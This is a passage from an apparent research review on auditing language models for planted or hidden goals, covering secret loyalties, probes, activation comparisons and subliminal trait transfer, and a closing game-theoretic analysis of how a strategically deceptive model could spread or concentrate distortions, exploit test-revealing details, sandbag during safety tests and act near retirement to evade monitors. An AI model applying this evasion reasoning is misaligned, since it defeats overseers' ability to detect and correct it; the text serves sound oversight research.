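Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied an even narrower goal. They trained models of three sizes to favour a particular person in certain circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The models favoured that person about 70% of the time in those circumstances and at most 2.5% of the time in similar ones.

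Auditors used five prompting techniques and collected 30 answers with each. They detected nothing when they knew only that the model might have a hidden goal, or that the goal might be loyalty to somebody. Knowing the circumstances but not the person did not help either, probably because the behaviour required both. When the auditors knew the person but not the circumstances, they detected the loyalty in about 5% of answers. The highest rate for any technique on any of the three models was 17%.

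A hint about the beneficiary therefore helped, but the audits still mostly failed. Zero detections in 30 answers rules out only detection rates above about 10%, and the evidence is weaker than that because the answers came from ten prompts, each repeated three times.

Auditors who knew the circumstances and the person the model was loyal to could bring out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations run by Petri. But the smallest untrained model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations. An auditor therefore needs a comparison to tell a planted loyalty from ordinary compliance. In one test on the middle-sized model, Lamerton and Roger put other people's names into the same prompts. They recorded loyal behaviour in 18% of answers for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others.

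An auditor with no hint about the goal could try every combination of beneficiary and circumstance, but with 100 possibilities for each and 20 conversations per pair, the audit would take 200,000 conversations. A company auditing its purchasing assistant has an easier task because it has a list of its suppliers and can guess which decisions matter most.

Lamerton and Roger also provide an unusually direct comparison of a broad and a narrow goal. A less selective version of the middle-sized model showed the behaviour in 22% of the wrong circumstances, compared with 1.5% for the main version. Auditors who knew the person's name detected the broader loyalty in 8 of 150 answers and the narrower one in 5 of 150. When they also knew the circumstances, they brought out the broader loyalty in 14 of 20 conversations and the narrower one in 10 of 20. Both differences are consistent with broad goals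 being easier to find, but chance could easily explain them. Auditors who didn't know the person's name found neither loyalty.

### Looking for a goal without its trigger

Searching for the right situation is expensive, so some researchers look for traces that a goal leaves elsewhere. One place to look is the model's ordinary answers. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, uses a base model, a language model that has finished pretraining but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. The base model calculates how probable an answer x would be from an assistant with a suspected intention, A, and from one that fits another description, B:

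score = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

The auditor adds up the scores of many answers. In one experiment, the system prompt gave a model a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully because it had no opportunity to cause harm. Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious. In 94% of comparisons, 30 of the remaining answers still had a higher total score than 30 answers from a model without the secret desire. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but GPT-4.1, which judged the answers directly, ranked them correctly only 48% of the time, and the model that wrote them did so 36% of the time.

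This is a pooled test, and the evidence builds up much as it does in the sum test. In another experiment, one model was instructed to love owls and another to love trains, and both wrote sequences of numbers. One sequence from each ranked them correctly 62% of the time, and 30 from each did so 96% of the time. If the scores were normal and independent, 30 sequences would give about 95%.

A model that acts on its goal only rarely might therefore still leave a faint trace in everything it writes. It is unknown whether goals acquired in training leave such a trace, because Amram's models had their intentions in the prompt for every answer. A goal that stays inactive until a trigger appears may leave no trace before then.

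The auditor also needs specific suspicions. Given 30 answers and six possible prompts, the auditor identified the right prompt 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A general description of an assistant with "a hidden intention" was less useful, because a longer version of it also led the auditor to flag the model that openly loved owls.

#### Questioning a student

Prasanna and colleagues use *distillation*, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). They hoped the student would pick up the teacher's hidden behaviour faster than the habit of denying that behaviour. The teachers were *AuditBench* models that had learned their behaviours from documents. Each student started as a copy of the original model that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to make the teachers, and was trained on its teacher's answers to general requests.

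When a system prompt encouraged the models to answer directly, the teachers confessed in 22% of answers and the students in 65%. With a neutral prompt, the rates were 4% and 16%. The student rates come from whichever stage of training produced the most confessions, so luck raises them somewhat. But students of a teacher with no hidden behaviour rarely confessed: at most 1.5% of the time for 12 of the 14 behaviours and 16.5% for the other two. A separate AI auditor that did not know the behaviours identified at least the right topic from three answers 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers.

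Students confessed more when their teachers showed the behaviour often. Yet removing every visible example from the training answers made no significant difference. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that behaviours a teacher shows often are more prominent in its internal activity, which subtly affects even its unrelated answers. If so, distillation could reveal a goal that the teacher hardly acts on, although broad goals would still be easier to find.

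The method failed in important cases. When the teachers had stronger training against confessing, the students' average confession rate was only 7%. A smaller student model reached 18%, which was lower than the teachers' own rate. Prasanna and colleagues now recommend using an earlier version of the suspect model as the student. They also think the teacher may need to be able to describe its own behaviour, because a model that simply reacts to a trigger may have nothing to confess.

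#### Measuring how quickly a model learns to misbehave

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model to show the behaviour they are worried about. They use examples without any trigger and let training change only a small random share of the model's parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden situation should learn faster to show it everywhere than one that doesn't.

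They made five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers, for example by ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish these models from honest controls, but training 5% of the adjustable numbers did. This method also separated seven *AuditBench* models from an ordinary one, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours, not instances of them. Kane and colleagues had selected those seven partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly, so the result may not hold for subtler ones.

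Unlike the other experiments with hidden behaviours, this study included some that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't, but only in response to unusual prompts. Training 5% of the numbers produced this behaviour at 64% of the level that full training did. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which a large earlier search had not found in this model. Part of the gap might arise because safety training discourages anger and drug advice more strongly than false claims about code.

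That possibility is another form of the baseline problem, because an auditor needs to know how quickly an innocent model would learn the same thing. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses behaviours. The auditor must also suspect a behaviour before looking for it, and even after a positive result does not know when the model would show it.

### What planted goals cannot show

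Some of the best audit results depend on traces of the training that planted the goal. When the *AuditBench* investigator made one model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training conversations, which revealed both the trigger and the favouritism. A goal that arose in ordinary training might not come from such a set of examples. Planting can also leave accidental clues. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a data error had taught some of their original models to add an invented user reply after their own answers, and they had to retrain the affected models.

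Planted goals could also be *harder* to find than natural ones, because researchers can train a model to show a behaviour only in precisely chosen circumstances. A goal that developed on its own might also affect the model's behaviour in similar situations, producing the gradual rise in risk that Jones and colleagues use for their forecasts. Nobody knows how often natural goals would have such precise triggers.

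The planted models also do not reliably recognise audits and plan how to evade them, which is the ability that would matter most in a strategic model. Prasanna and colleagues point out that no existing model organism does this reliably. The *AuditBench* models habitually refuse to confess, whereas a strategic model could judge when an opportunity to pursue its goal was real and behave well the rest of the time. Tests on natural behaviours such as Qwen's false claims only partly fill this gap, because researchers can test only behaviours that somebody has already found.

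## Does spreading a goal through a network or its training data hide it?

An auditor who can read a model's internal activity may be able to detect a hidden goal without recreating the situation that triggers it. Spreading the goal over thousands of parts of the network does little to hide it if the auditor knows which pattern of activity to look for. But that pattern is hard to find, and a pattern that identifies one kind of lie often fails on another. Spreading a trait over thousands of training examples hides it better, because each example can look harmless.

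### A faint signal in thousands of units

As a language model processes text, each of its units produces a number, called an *activation*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to brain activity, which is also hard to decipher. One reason for the difficulty is *distributed representation*, in which a concept is usually a pattern across many units and one unit takes part in many concepts. A unit in the purchasing assistant might respond slightly to the favoured supplier, but also to dates and French, so someone studying only that unit would not discover the preference.

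Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, and each unit's activation varies from one input to the next with a standard deviation of 1. Whenever the assistant favours its supplier, every unit shifts by 0.1, some up and some down. An auditor who watched one unit and guessed whether the assistant was favouring the supplier would be right 52% of the time. If the auditor adds up all the activations, reversing the sign of those that shift down, the total moves by 4,096 × 0.1, or about 410. If the units vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of √4,096 = 64, so it shifts by 6.4 standard deviations. The auditor could then guess correctly 99.9% of the time from a single reading of the layer.

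This is the sum test again, but the auditor has to know which units shift up and which shift down. Summing the squared activations removes the need to know the directions but loses most of the evidence. This sum shifts by only 0.45 standard deviations, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the shift about 12% of the time.

An auditor can estimate the signs from labelled examples by averaging the activations when the assistant favours the supplier and subtracting the average when it does not. The resulting list of 4,096 differences is a *direction*, and the table shows how far the preference moves the activations along it.

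| Labelled examples of each kind | Shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| Direction known exactly | 6.4 |

Real units do not vary independently. If every pair of units had a correlation of 0.01 and the preference pushed all the units the same way, the shift would shrink from 6.4 standard deviations to 1.0, because the noise they share would also move them all the same way. If the preference pushed half the units up and half down, the shared noise would cancel out and the shift would stay at about 6.4. So how well a preference is hidden depends less on how many units it affects than on how closely its pattern resembles the network's ordinary variation.

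### What a probe needs

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a network's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes as the lie detectors needing the least computation for language models, since they take one sum per answer and no extra run of the model. A probe works only if the network represents the property it is meant to detect roughly as a shift along one direction, and if that direction keeps its meaning in new situations.

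Nobody has labelled examples of a naturally hidden goal, so researchers mostly train probes on lies they instructed a model to tell. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations as it completed factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test with a 1% false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* repeated the work and found that the published code had set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

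They then tried this kind of probe and two other detectors on 13 models they had trained to deny a hidden behaviour, such as underperforming at mathematics. The table gives the median *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | 85% | 52% |
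| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier of replies to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

A language model that read the suspect models' written reasoning scored 82% on models trained to lie. But the researchers had kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed, which made the lies easier to detect.

The fall to 52% makes the first probe look worse than it is. Given one lie and one honest answer from the trained models, it scored the lie higher about 75% of the time. Much of the fall came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using answers to ordinary instructions. An auditor with honest answers to similar questions could set a better threshold. The auditor could also average the scores of many answers, though this wouldn't help with a model that lied only once. If the scores were normally distributed and independent, 25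 lies would have a higher average score than 25 honest answers more than 99.9% of the time.

Pooling scores makes detection worse if the probe's direction is wrong. Al Zami and colleagues worked with Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show it knows. A standard probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored the lie higher than an honest answer only 12% of the time, so an auditor who averaged more of its scores would become more confident of the wrong verdict.

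*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) suggests a remedy. Its researchers had models play honest and deceptive characters, and found that probes restricted to the main differences between characters worked better on new kinds of lie. Al Zami and colleagues extended the set of characters and built a direction from it. On three of the four models, that direction was better at ranking lies than probes trained on a single set of lies. They then compared lies with honest denials that used the same words, "I do not know the answer." On two of the models, their three main role-play directions did no better on this test than random directions could, because they had mostly been tracking the wording.

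To detect whether a model knew an answer it denied knowing, Al Zami and colleagues used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question, then calculated the difference between the two sets' average activations. The direction given by this difference separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, did so narrowly on a third and failed on the fourth. With the false-alarm rate set at 1% of the honest answers in each set of tests, the most that any of their six detectors caught on any model was 47% of the lies.

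These results are a poor basis for clearing a model of deception, though an auditor can still use a weak probe to decide where to look. A lie detector might also miss the purchasing assistant's bias towards the supplier, because a slightly favourable description need not contain a false statement. Probes may have missed Oak in the sandbagging game for the same reason. A probe trained to detect favouritism towards the supplier would be more direct, but somebody would first have to suspect the preference and collect examples of it. Suitable examples are easier to find for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of reward hacking, which the company's probes can detect while a model works.

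### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor with no specific suspicion can look for whatever training changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a method that runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and averages the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. One tool translates the difference into words. The researchers also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the change. With the difference added, a model that had learned false facts about baking described a drink in the language of cake recipes.

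With this information and five questions to each model, an AI investigator identified at least the general subject of the training in 91% of the cases it examined. An investigator that could only question the models succeeded in 39%, even with 50 questions. The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example shared a theme, so a model could improve its predictions by always favouring that theme.

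Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding just one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened it substantially. When the data contained equal amounts of ordinary text and text about the false facts, the investigators' average grade never rose above the mark for naming the general subject. The models still learned most of the false facts, although one Llama model learned them less well. Broad training for conversation left little or no detectable trace, so this method might miss a goal that developed during varied training.

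Diluting the data hides a goal less well from a method that counts small changes in the model's predictions. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two versions of the model give to every possible next token at many points in ordinary text. At each point, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most, then it counts which tokens appear on the most lists. A slight preference for the word "cake" that would mean little at one point stands out if it recurs at thousands. The method still found relevant words when unrelated text outweighed the training documents two to one. In models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases.

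Both methods need an earlier version of the model that lacks the goal. If the purchasing assistant acquired its preference before the earlier version was saved, both versions have the preference, and subtracting one from the other cancels it out. An overseer should therefore keep copies from several stages of training, including early ones.

### Comparing a model with other models

Other models can serve as the baseline instead. Researchers often break activations down into *features*, directions that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic. A *sparse dictionary* is a learned list of features in which only a few are active at once. One dictionary can cover two models, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that training a small joint dictionary favours features that both models use over features unique to one, unless the unique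 ones are active more often. A goal that is rarely active could therefore be left out of the dictionary.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to avoid this competition. They train a dictionary, which they call an atlas, on four reference models. To audit a fifth model, they use the atlas to predict as much of its activity as possible, then train a second dictionary on the remainder. Anything the reference models share should mostly disappear, leaving the features specific to the fifth model.

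Wu and Che planted three goals in a Mistral and a Qwen model: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the remaining features by how much more active each was in answers that showed the goal than in control answers. The planted goal ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, it ranked 12th with a dictionary trained on the audited model alone and 9th with a two-model dictionary. Suppressing the highest-ranked directions while the models wrote cut the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none, although Wu and Che warn that this can also make answers generic.

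The test began with prompts that already brought out the planted goals every time, so it is good evidence that an atlas can locate the cause of a behaviour somebody has noticed, but weaker evidence that an atlas could find an unknown goal. To find one, an auditor would have to sort through thousands of features without knowing which prompts mattered.

The choice of reference models also determines what looks odd. If all four favour familiar brands, brand bias looks normal in the atlas. In the untampered Qwen model, the second dictionary contained features for restricting rights during emergencies and suspending news media during unrest. Wu and Che caution that a panel with more closely related models might have absorbed these features. A model can differ from the panel for many reasons besides a hidden goal.

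### Putting internal activity into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under investigation. The first copy writes a description of a list of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first copy to put useful information into the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention it.

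The training does not directly reward true or complete descriptions, and they may easily leave out a faint, constant preference. In the example of 4,096 units, the shift of 0.1 amounts to only about 1% of each unit's variance, so omitting it would hardly harm the reconstruction. A sparse dictionary has the same weakness because it also learns by reconstructing activations. Both methods may be better at showing a strong, momentary thought than a slight, constant shift, which a probe with the right direction could detect.

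Anthropic's interpretability team is nevertheless putting more effort into such tools. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on 3 December, that a complete account of a network's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic found in April that Mythos Preview was weak at unwritten reasoning, but these changes make that finding less reassuring about newer models.

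Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a flaw that no efficient test will find, so better tools cannot remove every limit on detection.

### Traits that pass through harmless examples

A model can also acquire a trait from training data that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that wasn't made up solely of properly formatted numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) puts the discarded share at 23% to 38%. They then trained a "student" model on the remaining lists, without ever showing it the instruction about the animal. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it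 had before the training. They did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different original models.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per animal and found the effect both more common and more fragile than Cloud and colleagues had. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% when the test used no system prompt. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

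The result also depended on how Nief and colleagues trained the student. *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Its *rank* limits how many independent changes the add-on can make. The effect was strongest at an intermediate rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and vanished when they trained all the parameters, which is why they call it an artefact. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* notes that another team also found the effect only with low-rank training, but considers this part of the mechanism. The risk to a company that uses LoRA is the same under either interpretation.

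#### Where the signal is

The student had learned its preference from thousands of lists of numbers, but Nief and colleagues found that the preference was active mainly at one word in the system prompt, "Qwen". When they switched off the add-on only where the model read that word, most of the effect disappeared.

In the data as well, a trait that seems to be spread over a whole text may depend on a small part of it, as with the watermarks. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment that looked for *divergence tokens*, the places where the teacher and the student would predict different numbers. Ignoring those tokens during training eliminated the effect. Another explanation of the effect is that some tokens are entangled, so making a certain number more likely also makes the word "cat" more likely.

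Paraphrased text, like numbers, can pass a teacher model's preferences to its students. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes student models trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Two of five animal preferences passed on strongly, two weakly and one not at all, even after two AI judges and a keyword filter had checked the text. The researchers could not rule out that slight differences in meaning had survived these checks.

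Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed the teacher's text. Their student wrote its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden preference scored them. The student still acquired the preference. The transfer stopped when they removed the differences between this judge's scores and another judge's, and they detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. A reviewer who read every training answer in such a system would see only the student's own writing.

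Traits do not seem to grow steadily stronger as models train one another. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that seven traits faded or held steady over successive generations. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which an overseer might notice. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 traits and found consistent clusters of traits that transfer to one another, although traits varied a lot in how strongly they transmitted themselves. An auditor might therefore notice a related trait before the hidden goal itself.

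#### Why filtering single examples fails

Suppose the purchasing assistant writes 10,000 documents for training its successor, and its preference raises each document's suspicion score by 0.05 standard deviations. A filter that discards 1% of honest documents would discard about 1.1% of the assistant's. Before filtering, the preference raises the sum of the scores by 5 standard deviations. After filtering, it still raises the sum by about 4.8, so the filter removes almost none of the signal. Most of the extra documents discarded by a stricter filter would be harmless.

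Testing the documents as a set only helps if the overseer uses a score that responds to the preference. A reviewer who looks for mentions of the supplier will find none in lists of numbers, however many they pool. Amram's base model could usually detect a love of owls in such lists, but Amram had told it what to look for.

Training a trial copy on the documents and then examining it requires less guesswork. An AI investigator compared one of Cloud and colleagues' student models with its original version and identified the student's preference for cats without asking it any questions. The words available to the investigator included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the student had trained only on numbers.

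A company that tried this would need to start the copy from the same model as the real successor and use the same training method and system prompt, since changing any of these can make the effect disappear. It should also train the copy on the assistant's documents alone, because mixing in other text weakens the traces. If the company does not need documents from this particular assistant, an unrelated model could write them instead, which has prevented the transfer in most experiments so far.

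## Would a strategically deceptive model choose many small distortions or a few large ones?

A model that planned its own concealment would weigh what each pattern gains against the risk of being noticed. If every distortion brings some gain, many small ones are attractive when the overseer has a poor baseline for comparison, and a few large ones are attractive when the overseer checks little of the model's work. If only one decisive act brings any gain, the model can't divide it into smaller ones and has to judge whether the opportunity is real. Observations of current models don't yet show which pattern they would choose.

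### When every distortion brings some gain

Suppose the purchasing assistant values every extra dollar that its favoured supplier receives. If an alarm is raised, the company recovers the money and retrains the assistant. Let G be the gain, q the chance of an alarm, and L the penalty, which is the amount the assistant would give up to avoid retraining. The expected result is (1 − q) × G − q × L. An honest assistant also risks a false alarm, so the incentive to deceive is the difference between this result and the expected result of being honest.

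In the earlier example, a $50 tilt in each of 10,000 orders raised the standardised sum of the monitor's scores by 7. Each extra dollar of tilt per order gains $10,000 a year and, if the scores rise in proportion to the tilt, raises the sum by 0.14. Steering the large contract gains $500,000 and raises the chance of a single-item alarm from 5% to 25%. The table compares the contract with the best possible tilt. In the last two rows, the overseer raises both alarm thresholds because its baseline could be wrong by up to 0.07 in either direction.

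| Baseline | Penalty | Best tilt per order | Expected gain from tilt | Expected gain from contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | $10 | $60,000 | $376,000 |
| Exact | $1 million | None | $0 | $177,000 |
| Uncertain | None | $51 | $476,000 | $390,000 |
| Uncertain | $1 million | $47 | $441,000 | $208,000 |

When the baseline is exact, the assistant does better by steering the contract than by tilting. Any penalty above about $660,000 makes even the smallest tilt worse than honesty, while steering the contract remains worthwhile until the penalty reaches $1.9 million. When the baseline is uncertain, tilting does better, because a tilt of $47 carries only a 2% risk of an alarm.

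The contract does well here because this monitor's score rises much less than the cost does. If scores rose in strict proportion to total distortion, a model could hide far more by spreading it over many small distortions.

Low coverage favours steering the contract over tilting routine orders. If the monitor reads a random tenth of the assistant's work, steering the contract raises the risk of an alarm by about 4 percentage points instead of 20. With an exact baseline and no penalty, the best tilt rises to $33 per order and its expected gain to $189,000, but the contract's expected gain rises to $457,000. A company with this monitor should therefore read every large contract before it pays to read more routine orders.

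### When only one act matters

Small distortions don't help with some goals. The supplier might need one particular contract to survive, or a model might want to reverse the result of the one experiment that decides whether its developer releases it. If success is worth V, the penalty for being caught is L, and the chance of being caught is q, a large distortion is worthwhile when (1 − q) × V exceeds q × L, or when q is below V/(V + L). A model for which V equals L would accept any risk below 50%. A monitor with a 25% chance of catching the distortion would deter only a model for which V is less than a third of L.

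The penalty for being discovered also depends on what the model expects to happen otherwise. A model that expects to stay in use for years would lose many later opportunities, so it has a reason to wait for a safer one. It has little to lose if its developer is about to replace it. An overseer should therefore watch a model especially closely just before retiring it.

### Low stakes and irreversible acts

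An overseer can safely miss individual distortions in Paul Christiano's low-stakes setting, where only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the model. The model must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources before retraining takes effect.

Let ρ be the most that any single decision can matter, k the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. The developer aims to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within a constant multiple of ρ × k × √T. Quadrupling T only doubles this limit, so the permitted average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

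The product ρ × k is roughly the damage a model can do before retraining catches up. If the purchasing assistant can overcharge by at most $50 on an order and retraining takes four weeks, or about 770 orders, the product is about $38,000. The $50 limit no longer holds if the assistant also handles even one $500,000 contract.

The limit comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system keeps adjusting to new examples. The theory guarantees the limit only for a class of problems simpler than training a neural network. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but has not proved it.

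Retraining corrects diffuse harm only if the feedback identifies it as harm. Reviewers who can't see a $50 overcharge will rate tilted and honest recommendations the same, so retraining will leave the tilt in place. If they slightly prefer the warmer descriptions, retraining will strengthen the tilt. Christiano also warns that even if every change is slow and small, the world could still deteriorate through thousands of changes that nobody understands.

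Even perfect feedback cannot undo an irreversible act. If a model has sent its files to a computer outside the company, retraining the original does not change the copy. Overseers can reduce this danger by limiting what one decision can do, for example by having other staff collect the bids for large contracts. The assistant could then skew only routine orders, and the company would have time to notice and retrain it.

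### What each pattern requires of the model

Spreading a distortion across many conversations requires consistency, but a deployed model often handles each conversation separately, without knowing what its other copies have done. A uniform tilt needs no coordination, because every copy has the same preference. Keeping to a planned number of distortions is harder. To distort about 20 orders in 10,000, each copy would have to distort its order with a probability of 0.2%, and the total would usually fall between 11 and 29. If each copy instead acted whenever an order seemed safe, the distortions would cluster in similar orders, and an overseer who sampled those orders would find many at once.

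Each small distortion is also another chance for the model's written reasoning to reveal the motive. If the developer keeps training on recent conversations, training will tend to remove any distortion that lowers the model's reward, but not a behaviour that never occurs during training.

A model that hides its goal through a few large distortions needs to be confident that it is not being tested when it attempts one. Suppose nine out of ten apparent opportunities are tests, and the model cannot tell which one is real. Tests always expose an attempt, and attempts at real opportunities succeed 75% of the time. An attempt then has a 7.5% chance of success, so it is worthwhile only if the model values success at more than 12 times the penalty for failure.

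Suppose the model notices a detail that is nine times as common in real work as in tests. The opportunity is then as likely to be real as to be a test, the chance of success rises to 37.5%, and success has to be worth only 1.7 times the penalty to justify the attempt. One unrealistic detail, repeated in every test, can therefore undo most of the deterrence. This matters less for catching a small, constant distortion, because a model that overcharges by $50 reveals little in any one test and can behave the same way in tests and in real work.

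### When the overseer can respond

An overseer who expects concealment can change the tests, and a strategic model can change its pattern in response. Ker followed his image experiments with *Batch steganography and the threshold game* (*Security, Steganography, and Watermarking of Multimedia Contents IX*, 2007). In this game, the sender decides how to spread a message of fixed size across the images, and the warden counts how many images score above a threshold.

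The same game applies to suspicion scores. For a given total distortion, the model's best strategy is the one that pushes the fewest extra outputs over the threshold. The table shows the result for normally distributed scores and a threshold of 2.

| Shift in each distorted output | Extra outputs over the threshold per 100 units of total distortion |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 27.3 |
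| 10 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 4.9 |

A tiny shift rarely pushes an output over the threshold, while a huge one nearly always does but uses a lot of distortion on an output that counts only once. Intermediate shifts are therefore the easiest to detect. In this game too, Ker found that an intermediate spread was never best for the sender.

Whether a model is safer spreading its distortion thinly or concentrating it depends on the threshold and on how much distortion one output can hold. In this example, spreading is safer if the limit per output is 10 units, but concentrating is safer if it is 20. With a threshold of 0, tiny shifts push about 40 more outputs over the threshold per 100 units of distortion, and larger shifts always push fewer, so the model should concentrate. With a threshold of 4, tiny shifts push almost no outputs over, so it should spread.

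A model that knew the threshold could choose whichever pattern the count misses. An overseer can reduce this advantage by keeping the threshold secret or by using several, as higher criticism does. Wu (2019), in *Steganographer Identification*, cautioned that nobody could confirm the theory of extreme spreading without testing it against practical pooled detectors. In later image experiments, the safest load for each image depended on its content.

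#### Why both sides should be unpredictable

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Content-Adaptive Steganography* notes that Ker's solutions are pure strategies, meaning that each side makes a single fixed choice. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses at random with set probabilities. *Game Theory and Adaptive Steganography* (Schöttle and Böhme, 2015) analyses a small case where mixing is necessary. A sender changes one of two parts of an image, one of which hides changes better, and the detector can inspect only one part.

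A detector that always inspects the part where changes are easiest to see will miss a sender who always hides them in the other part. But if the sender always uses that better hiding place, a detector that expects this will look there. Schöttle and Böhme prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. In it, both sides randomise, and the sender uses the better hiding place more often than the other.

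An *inspection game* applies this reasoning to an inspector with limited time. Suppose the company can read the large contract's file or audit the routine orders, but not both. Reading the file exposes a steered contract 90% of the time, and the audit exposes a $20 tilt, worth $200,000 a year, 60% of the time. The company recovers whatever it finds. The table shows the company's average loss.

| Company's check | Assistant steers the contract | Assistant tilts routine orders |
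|---|---|---|
| Reads the contract file | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Audits the routine orders | $500,000 | $80,000 |

If the company always reads the contract file, the assistant will tilt the orders, and the company will lose $200,000. If it always audits the orders, it will lose $500,000 on the contract. The company's best plan is to read the contract file 74% of the time and audit the orders the rest of the time, without revealing its choice in advance. It then loses about $168,000 on average, whatever the assistant does.

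In equilibrium, the company usually checks the contract, so the assistant steers it only 21% of the time, even though the contract is worth more. An outsider who saw mostly small tilts could wrongly conclude that the assistant preferred them.

The overseer also has to decide how long to watch. *A Network Security Classification Game* models a defender who must decide whether an intruder is a spy, based partly on attacks on a file server. If the defender fixes the number of observations in advance, the best rule is to compare the number of attacks with a threshold. The spy gains from every attack, so a spy who knew the threshold would gain the most without detection by stopping just short of it. The same problem arises in safety tests that limit a model's total score.

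### Behaving well until the tests end

A model might combine the two patterns by behaving well during testing and misbehaving freely afterwards. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this would be rational. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards. In a survival bandit, it must also keep a running total from crossing a limit.

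The agent in this model faces 50 safety tests. Each answer gets a danger score between 0 and 90, and the agent wants high scores because it is misaligned. If its running total reaches the limit, the developer shuts it down and it loses everything it has gained. If it stays below the limit, it gets a further period without supervision. The value of its best plan is

expected reward during testing + chance of passing × T′ × μ

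where T′ is the number of unsupervised steps and μ is the average reward from its favourite action, 78.4. With a limit of 200, the agent must gain less than 200 during the tests, but 100 unsupervised steps would bring an average of 7,840. It therefore has a strong incentive to hold back.

The simulated agents did so. With a lenient limit of 1,000, they took their favourite action, which was also the most dangerous, for roughly the first 5 to 10 tests, then switched to a mixture of safer ones. With a limit of 200, they switched sooner to the safest action, which has an average score of 2.4.

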